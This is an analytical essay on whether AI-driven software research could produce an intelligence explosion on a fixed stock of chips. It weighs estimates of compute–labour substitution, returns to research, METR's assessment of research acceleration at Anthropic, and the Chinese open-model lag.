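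In this version, adding chips doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling. If the company doubles its chips and uses them in the same proportions, its training run and its experiments both become twice as large, and it can still run only 46 experiments a week. The ceiling rises only if the company gives a larger share of its chips to experiments or stops making its training runs larger. During an explosion, a company could halve its training run, rely on better algorithms to keep the model as good as before, and run 92 near-frontier experiments a week.

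Davidson responds first that researchers might learn to predict results at full size from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. Second, past progress seems to be evidence against the sceptic's argument. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could before. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but algorithms have kept improving.

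The first response depends on how reliably small experiments predict large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, and the technique became valuable only in much larger models.

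Davidson's point about the past decade is weaker than it looks, for a reason given in the same article. Some algorithms save more compute the larger the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. They traced most of the progress they measured to two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Software may therefore have seemed to improve steadily because companies kept building larger models, which got more out of a few old ideas, and this could have hidden a slowdown in finding new ones.

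If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips would also lose the gains that come from larger training runs, even if it could test every idea it had. But Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and extrapolated the trend across five orders of magnitude to the size of leading models. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved a lot in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data explains this more easily. AI researchers might be able to keep producing better data on the chips they have. They might also find algorithms that work well at every size, though Epoch AI asks why people haven't already found them if doing so is easy.

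### Whether labour or compute is scarcer today

Every ceiling so far uses an α of 0.5, which assumes that labour and compute limit progress equally today. If labour is much scarcer than compute, adding labour helps far more than the table shows.

If an AI company had its current chips but only one researcher, who thought a tenth as fast as its real staff, the formula with a ρ of −0.4 and an α of 0.5 would imply that unlimited labour could make its research at most 5.7 times as fast. That is absurd, because real companies already do research much more than 5.7 times as fast as one slow researcher could with the same chips.

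The mistake is in the value of α, not the formula. Suppose the real company has 1,000 researchers and an α of 0.5 is right for it. By the same formula, the lone researcher progresses at about 1/1,880 of the company's pace, so the ceiling is about 10,600 times the lone researcher's pace. This researcher has far more compute than one person can use, and 1% more of it would make progress only about 0.025% faster, so the right α in that world is about 0.025. A ceiling is a multiple of the current pace, and we can't tell how high it is without knowing which input is scarce now.

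Real AI companies seem short of both researchers and compute. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers still ask for more compute. Spending gives a rough measure of the balance between the two. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its money efficiently, the share it spends on each input equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, with a central guess of about two-thirds.

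Raising α from a half to two-thirds greatly lowers the maximum speed of research. At a ρ of −0.2, the maximum falls from 32 times today's pace to 7.6. Across Ho and Whitfill's whole range, the maximum runs from 14 down to 4. At a ρ of −0.4, it falls from 5.7 to 2.8. Davidson's argument is also sensitive to α. Someone who thinks the maximum speed is at least 30 must put ρ above about −0.2 if α is a half, but above about −0.12 if α is two-thirds.

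Labour's share of research effort matters even if scarce compute does not cap the speed of research. Davidson and Houlden's central r of 1.2 assumes that this share is half. If it is only a third, r is 0.8, and software progress on fixed chips slows down instead of accelerating.

Estimates of α based on spending may be too high, however, because part of the compute bill now pays for labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In this calculation, chips that run AI researchers belong with wages, and only those that run experiments belong in K. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers could help to establish α, because at a ρ of −0.4, doubling labour makes progress 38% faster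 if α is a half and 23% faster if it is two-thirds. They would reveal very little about ρ, since doubling gives almost the same result whether or not there is a ceiling.

Past research spending provides a stronger test of ρ. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. With an elasticity below 1, its share of research spending should have shrunk as a result, yet it still seems to be more than half. This is evidence against a low ceiling if the input is raw compute, but not if the input is near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive as models have grown. Estimates from AI companies' own records also depend heavily on which of these two inputs is used.

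The need for human labour can create the same kind of ceiling. Tadepalli applies the formula to the separate tasks that make up research, with an elasticity of 0.61 between them. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort to at most about six times what people could manage alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. This ceiling rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks, whereas a ceiling caused by too few experiments rises only if the company gets more chips or makes its experiments need less compute.

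### How likely an explosion remains

In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. Here, an explosion means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Davidson thought the shortage of compute was unlikely to block the early stages, because any ρ between −0.2 and 0 gives similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But results within that range can differ by a factor of three well before then. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

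The estimate is compatible with Forethought's roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. Software progress could accelerate for a while and still fall well short of the 100,000-fold gain in a year that the definition requires. Epoch AI expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of software progress that large in a year. The two sides are therefore closer on the probability of an extreme explosion than their arguments suggest.

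How extreme Davidson's explosion would be depends on how fast software improves now. If efficiency triples every year, a 100,000-fold gain is more than ten years of progress. If it grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same gain is five years of progress. The manufacturing figure, with its ceiling of 5.7, would make the explosion impossible in the first case and would allow it in the second only if ideas got barely harder to find. A ρ of −0.2 allows the explosion in both cases if α is a half, but only in the second if α is two-thirds.

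## Statistical estimates from the history of AI research

Most of the dispute so far is about two numbers: the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labour, and the returns to software research, r. Manufacturing data, such as data from washing machine factories, can't settle either number, so several researchers have turned to the history of AI research, though it is short and companies keep much of it secret.

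### What four companies spent on chips and staff

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). Each observation is one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per researcher, and the elasticity determines how much more. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same. At an elasticity of 0.7, the company buys about 5 times as much compute per researcher, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. At an elasticity of 1, it buys 10 times as much and the shares don't change. At 2.5, it buys about 300 times as much, and compute takes most of the budget. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity as the slope of the line relating compute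 per researcher to the ratio of wages to compute prices, with both on logarithmic scales.

With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, because the companies had shifted their spending towards compute as it became far cheaper relative to wages. At any elasticity above 1, enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, so an explosion requires only that r exceed 1.

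Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more experiments, and a software explosion fails.

The same spending can support opposite conclusions because raw compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if chips become ten times cheaper while training runs become a hundred times larger, an experiment that uses 1% of a training run's compute costs ten times as much as before. If companies need raw compute, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, as people do when they can easily switch to it. If they need near-frontier experiments instead,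 they were spending more on something that had become expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on parts of the data and with a different way of calculating compute prices. The brackets show standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the data.

| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
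| All companies and years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute figure in the last row is 0.89, which is below 1. In the constant-elasticity formula, this corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, inside the range Davidson considers most likely. That would cap research speed at about 300 times today's pace if compute and labour matter equally today, or about 30 times if compute's weight is two-thirds. So the choice of price data alone can determine whether the estimate implies a ceiling on research speed, though the ceiling here is high.

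The weakest part of the data is research compute. Companies don't publish it, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They define the number of near-frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so in their data this number never changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

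The assumption also affects what the second estimate measures. It sets research compute at a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate then depends on how headcount changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute. A result near zero means companies didn't employ fewer people as labour became more expensive relative to chips. But these were young companies growing quickly, so their hiring is weak evidence about whether a million AI researchers could make up for a lack of experiments.

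Whitfill and Wu see merit in each version. The data on raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. That test would be more convincing if they had measured research compute separately from training compute. They also treat all labour as equally skilled, so neither version shows what smarter or faster researchers could do with the same experiments.

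### Estimates of r from papers and efficiency

Estimating r requires measures of research input and software progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They measured research input by counting the papers on each field in OpenAlex, a public database. They measured software progress using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen.

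Their central estimates of r, with 90% intervals in parentheses, were about 1.2 for reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7), 1.3 for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and 1.9 for language models (1.1 to 3.2). Chan and colleagues note that these intervals are wide. One reason is that Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. The data for chess programs are much better, because ratings show how strong the programs were at each date. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.1.

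Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves that work out. It also leaves out the work of the many people at AI companies who train models and publish nothing.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold. With compute counted as two-thirds of research input, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. That makes r slightly less than 1. Including academic research might raise r, because academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly.

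An r estimated in this way describes growth in both labour and compute, but only labour grows in a software intelligence explosion. If labour accounts for a third of research input and the elasticity is 1, Ho and Whitfill's estimates have to be divided by three. This lowers the figure for language models from 1.9 to 0.6 and the one from OpenAI's records to about 0.3. Under these assumptions, the historical evidence that seemed to favour an explosion counts against it.

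Faster software progress could reverse this again. For progress to accelerate on fixed chips at OpenAI's growth rates, software efficiency would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year if labour's share is a third, or about ninefold if it is a half. Epoch AI's best guess is that it improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The best guess therefore implies acceleration if labour's share is a half, but not if it is a third.

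### Capability and efficiency measured separately

Tadepalli's model is the most ambitious attempt to use this kind of data. In it, growth accelerates only if capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the work each chip does on those tasks) both improve quickly enough. If capability lags, the tasks left to people hold research back, and if efficiency lags, there is too little AI labour for the tasks AI can do.

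To measure capability, Tadepalli used the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli converted it into the share of research work that AI can do, based on how many hours of that work are in tasks of each length. On the baseline figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't yet do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute, which gives an r for capability of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

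The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took people 18.5 hours, while AI research projects can take months. Including all tasks longer than one hour would reduce the r for capability to about 1.4, still above the threshold.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli divided the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff at leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. The last column shows what r for efficiency would be if each estimate were the only evidence.

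| Evidence on efficiency | Yearly improvement | Weight | r for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| Compute to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.2 |
| Compute to train image recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.1 |
| Compute to train language models, counting only advances that help equally at every size | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.1 |
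| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | | 1.07 |

The 95% interval around the average runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Prices have the largest weight because the model depends on the cost of running AI researchers, not the cost of training them. But the price data cover only open models over about a year and a half, and the staff figures cover a different period.

Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% of simulated draws that ended in an explosion as a probability, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulation is more useful for showing how much the result depends on efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate of that progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest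 fifth.

The model leaves out experiments, but the same data allow a rough estimate of how much experiments might matter. If experiment compute counts as two-thirds of research input, that input grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the central estimate of r for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

### Advances that pay off only in large training runs

The 1.1-fold figure in the table is so low because it leaves out scale-dependent algorithms, which save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. If most past progress came from such algorithms, much of it might not have happened without more chips.

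Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where past gains in training efficiency came from. An earlier statistical study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects, including that of replacing the older LSTM design.

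The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and they extrapolated that it reached about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They estimate that models became 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for all but a factor of about 2.6 of that gain, and the benefits of both depend on scale.

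This makes the measured rate of software progress depend on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2017, never found another algorithm, and trained larger models every year. Its software would seem to improve every year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, but it wouldn't have improved at all compared with the original Transformer. Using the LSTM as the baseline would therefore attribute gains from additional compute to software research.

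Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how large the difference could be, using figures from an earlier version of the same research. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. In training runs that stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the Transformer. Substituting the slower rate would lower Ho and Whitfill's r for language models from 1.9 to a little over 1, even before correcting for labour's share.

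The dependence on scale may be even stronger. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at every size. Forethought cites two other studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, which kept growing with compute.

In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher James Tillman discusses with Davidson what this means for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. Suppose a new algorithm is four times as efficient as its predecessor in a full-size training run, twice as efficient at a hundredth of the size, and no better at a ten-thousandth. A company that gives each of its million AI researchers a tiny share of its chips could test this algorithm, see no gain, and discard it. Adding more researchers would make each experiment smaller, and they might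 miss the best ideas.

Small experiments can reveal such ideas if researchers run them at several sizes. At a millionth of full size, the algorithm in this example would be only half as efficient as the old one. A researcher who saw it catch up between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of full size could predict that it would soon overtake the old one. Gundlach and colleagues similarly detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. But they already knew that Transformers work well at large sizes, and a researcher with a new idea wouldn't know whether it would.

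Forethought also argues that scale-dependence could favour an explosion. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, a company with far more compute than anyone has today might be able to find many new improvements, even if its stock of chips then stopped growing. On this view, past slow progress at 10^18 operations is a poor guide to progress at 10^27 or 10^32.

Some evidence suggests that rapid progress is possible without larger training runs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both used about the same amount of training compute. The improvement implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. Better training data may explain much of it.

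But good data can depend on compute that someone else has already used. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with only 3% of BERT's training compute, because it learned from BERT's outputs. The apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. During an intelligence explosion, a company could use its best model to teach smaller ones, which would give it more AI researchers per chip but wouldn't by itself produce a model better than its best one.

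None of these measurements properly covers post-training, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is scale-dependent too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured this directly.

### Compute and staff grew together

A more basic problem with all of these estimates is that compute, staff and software efficiency have grown quickly at the same time, so it is hard to tell which input caused the progress. OpenAI's growth rates are compatible with very different explanations. If labour alone drove software progress, r on fixed chips would be about 1.3, and progress would accelerate. If compute accounted for two-thirds of research input, r would be about 0.3, and if it accounted for all of it, r would be zero. Another ten years of steady growth in both inputs would not show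 which explanation is right.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a similar pattern, in which the time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, which makes a software-only explosion impossible. Tadepalli takes the figure of 46% for software's share of the growth in time horizons from this work and treats that share as progress that would continue on fixed chips. In the original model, however, that progress depends on growing investment in compute, so the true share on fixed chips could be much smaller. The central estimate for capability would drop under the threshold only if the share were below about 13%.

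Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem, because those with the most compute may also have the best researchers and data. Epoch AI's earlier study of language models assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result substantially in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

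Chan and colleagues judge that the joint growth of compute and software biases estimates of r upwards, because some gains credited to software came from chips. They also say the true value might be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out post-training and count a more capable AI only as a larger number of ordinary researchers. There is no good way to weigh these errors against each other with the existing data.

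The historical record shows roughly how fast software improved while every input was growing, and it puts r close enough to 1 that neither acceleration nor a slowdown would be surprising. No company has ever had its labour grow a thousandfold while its chips stayed the same, so the record can't show what would happen in that case.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would separate the effects of the inputs. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. Researchers could also retrain old models on new data to learn how much progress came from data, or test whether improvements found in small models also work in large ones. The last test is the most relevant to a compute shortage and the hardest for outsiders to run, because it needs as much compute as a leading company's main training run. AI companies may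 already be running a rough version of the first experiment by accident, as coding agents add research labour faster than data centres add chips.

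## Observation of AI companies as AI takes over research work

The recent progress of AI companies is some evidence of what happens when AI labour grows much faster than compute. The evidence is imperfect because the companies are still adding chips.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that software or a language model can grade.

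Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on the compute used in each kind of training, staffing records, employee surveys and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked only from this material and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025. Unreleased models matter to this result because, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger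 Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace.

The estimate is imprecise. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves. Progress may not have sped up as much on messier work, where success is hard to define.

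METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It also found no bottleneck, in compute or anything else, that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration, so its cause is much harder to verify than its size. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

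Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

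### Other explanations for the acceleration

A change in training methods could also have caused the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

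This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It would also make the doubling a poor basis for predicting future progress, since a company can adopt reasoning training only once. But it doesn't explain why METR, which has seen the redacted data, thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now.

Part of the change could also come from model size. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, fits the data quite well. If so, AI may still be speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

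### From lines of code to research progress

Other figures from Anthropic look much larger than a doubling. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports on a securities filing in which the company also said each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic estimated, based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work.

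An increase in code should produce a smaller increase in research progress, which partly explains the gap between 45 times the code and twice the progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, analyzed an earlier figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that code per contributor in the second quarter was eight times the 2021 to 2024 level. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding and other research work can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of 1, a researcher's total output rises by the square root of the increase in code. Eight times the code then means about 2.8 times the output.

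Research also depends on compute, not just researchers. Kwa uses a rule of thumb in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, 2.8 times the researcher output makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa shows that at eight times the code, the answer hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how easily coding replaces other research tasks. This is a mathematical coincidence that disappears at 45 times the code. The table gives the results of Kwa's formulas for both figures. This elasticity is different from the one between labour and compute.

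| Elasticity | Researcher output at 8 times the code | Research speed at 8 times the code | Researcher output at 45 times the code | Research speed at 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 4.0 |

Producing 45 times as much code might make research two to four times as fast on the same compute. The bottom of that range is hard to believe because it requires people to write code about 550 times as fast as before.

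But these calculations treat every line of code as equally useful. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If today's AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the middle estimate falls from 2.8 to about 2.4. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics to check one result.

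Surveys find a similar gap between activity and value. In a METR (2026) survey, participants said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Even these estimates may be too high. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%, though they were using much weaker tools and had much less experience with them.

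OpenAI's figures need the same caution. The company says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

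### How much extra labour a doubling would take

One can also work backwards from METR's result. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

If larger training runs and better software each used to supply half of the progress, and training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this software speed-up. If labour and experiments matter equally to software research and only labour has increased, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. After months of faster progress, the easiest ideas are gone, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers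 ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve times.

Kwa's estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's headline figure of 2. Kwa estimated about 2.8 times the researcher output for the second quarter of 2026, which falls in the middle of the year that METR studied. By Cotra's reasoning, that would make software progress 1.7 times as fast and total progress only about 1.3 times as fast. This is near METR's 1.4, the estimate that includes other companies' models.

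AI may have helped with much more than coding, or become much more useful after the spring. Or the true acceleration may be smaller than a doubling, or have other causes. A tenfold gain requires that the work AI hasn't sped up at all took up no more than a tenth of researchers' time before AI. Yet METR's understanding is that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

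If the doubling is real and AI caused it, it is evidence against the lowest estimates of the compute ceiling. With the elasticity from manufacturing and two-thirds of the weight on compute, even unlimited labour could make software progress only 2.8 times as fast, so Cotra's upper figure of three times would be impossible. With equal weights on compute and labour, a threefold speed-up would take about 22 times the labour. Higher ceilings are all compatible with what METR saw, because a speed-up of two or three times is too small to distinguish between them.

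### Compute inside the companies

METR's confidence about compute applies to training, but experiments use far more chips than training does, at least in Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. A company could therefore speed up its research by giving experiments more chips, without changing its training runs. METR's attribution to AI presumably allows for this, but its reasons are redacted.

Public figures on compute allocation, which Anthropic has proposed, would help separate the effect of labour from that of compute. If experiment compute had grown no faster than in earlier years while progress doubled, the case that labour caused the speedup would be much stronger. If experiment compute had grown much faster, it would explain some of the speedup.

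AI agents can increase the number of experiments a company runs on its existing chips by writing faster code and reducing the time chips sit idle. OpenAI's rising number of experiments could come from this extra labour, from more chips or from smaller experiments, and each explanation would have different implications for an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips. Gains from reducing idle time end once the chips are always busy.

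The absence of a bottleneck at Anthropic also doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped getting new chips. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by the same rule of thumb raises research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labour stays constant. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive, so research runs about 5.1 times as fast. Without the extra chips, it would run only twice as fast. A company could therefore accelerate for years while its compute grows, but slow down sharply if its stock of chips stopped growing.

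Surveys do little to fill this gap. The eight researchers whose guesses Davidson cites considered the effect of having better colleagues with the same compute, while METR's survey participants estimated the effect of AI tools on their own work. Neither set of answers shows how much losing half its chips would set back a company's research if it kept its AI researchers.

### Chinese developers and the compute gap

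Chinese developers come closer to that situation, because they have had to compete with far fewer chips. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates that China's best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

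If compute were the main constraint, the lag should be much longer. Suppose a developer has 7% of the leader's training compute and has to wait for better software to make up the difference. It would match the leader's current model after about 14 months if software efficiency improves tenfold each year, or about 29 months if it triples each year.

Some of this discrepancy comes from the measurements. The 7% compares two sites, not the compute that two developers used to train their models. Benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Leading American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the frontier is further ahead than the best public model.

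A bigger difficulty is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Kimi's maker Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). One American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

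To the extent that Chinese developers distilled American models, they benefited from the American companies' compute. Even without distillation, a follower can skip many experiments because it knows which methods have worked. A company leading an intelligence explosion would have no stronger model to distill and nobody's results to copy. The short Chinese lag therefore shows that catching up takes much less compute than leading, but it is weak evidence about how fast a leader could advance on a fixed stock of chips.

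The comparison shows that plentiful compute isn't enough to match the closed models. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet Raschka put its Ergo, the best American open model, about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. But Amazon may have used only a small share of its chips for Ergo.

### The sceptics' case

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted in March 2026 that AI would speed up AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that each added agent or chip brings more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

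One of Lambert's reasons is that AI is good at improving a single measurable result, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Most of the difficulty in post-training is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. Another reason is that similar agents tend to have similar ideas, and people have to direct them. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. Company leaders would also still decide who gets expensive compute, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

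METR's findings fit much of this. The acceleration it measured was on well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected AI to do best, and people still direct the most important work. Lambert also expected 2026 to "feel like a huge step". But a doubling within a year is a lot of progress for such a wasteful process, and METR saw no sign that the waste would soon stop it. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that AI might soon make important contributions by itself. If it does, human direction would be less of a bottleneck, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

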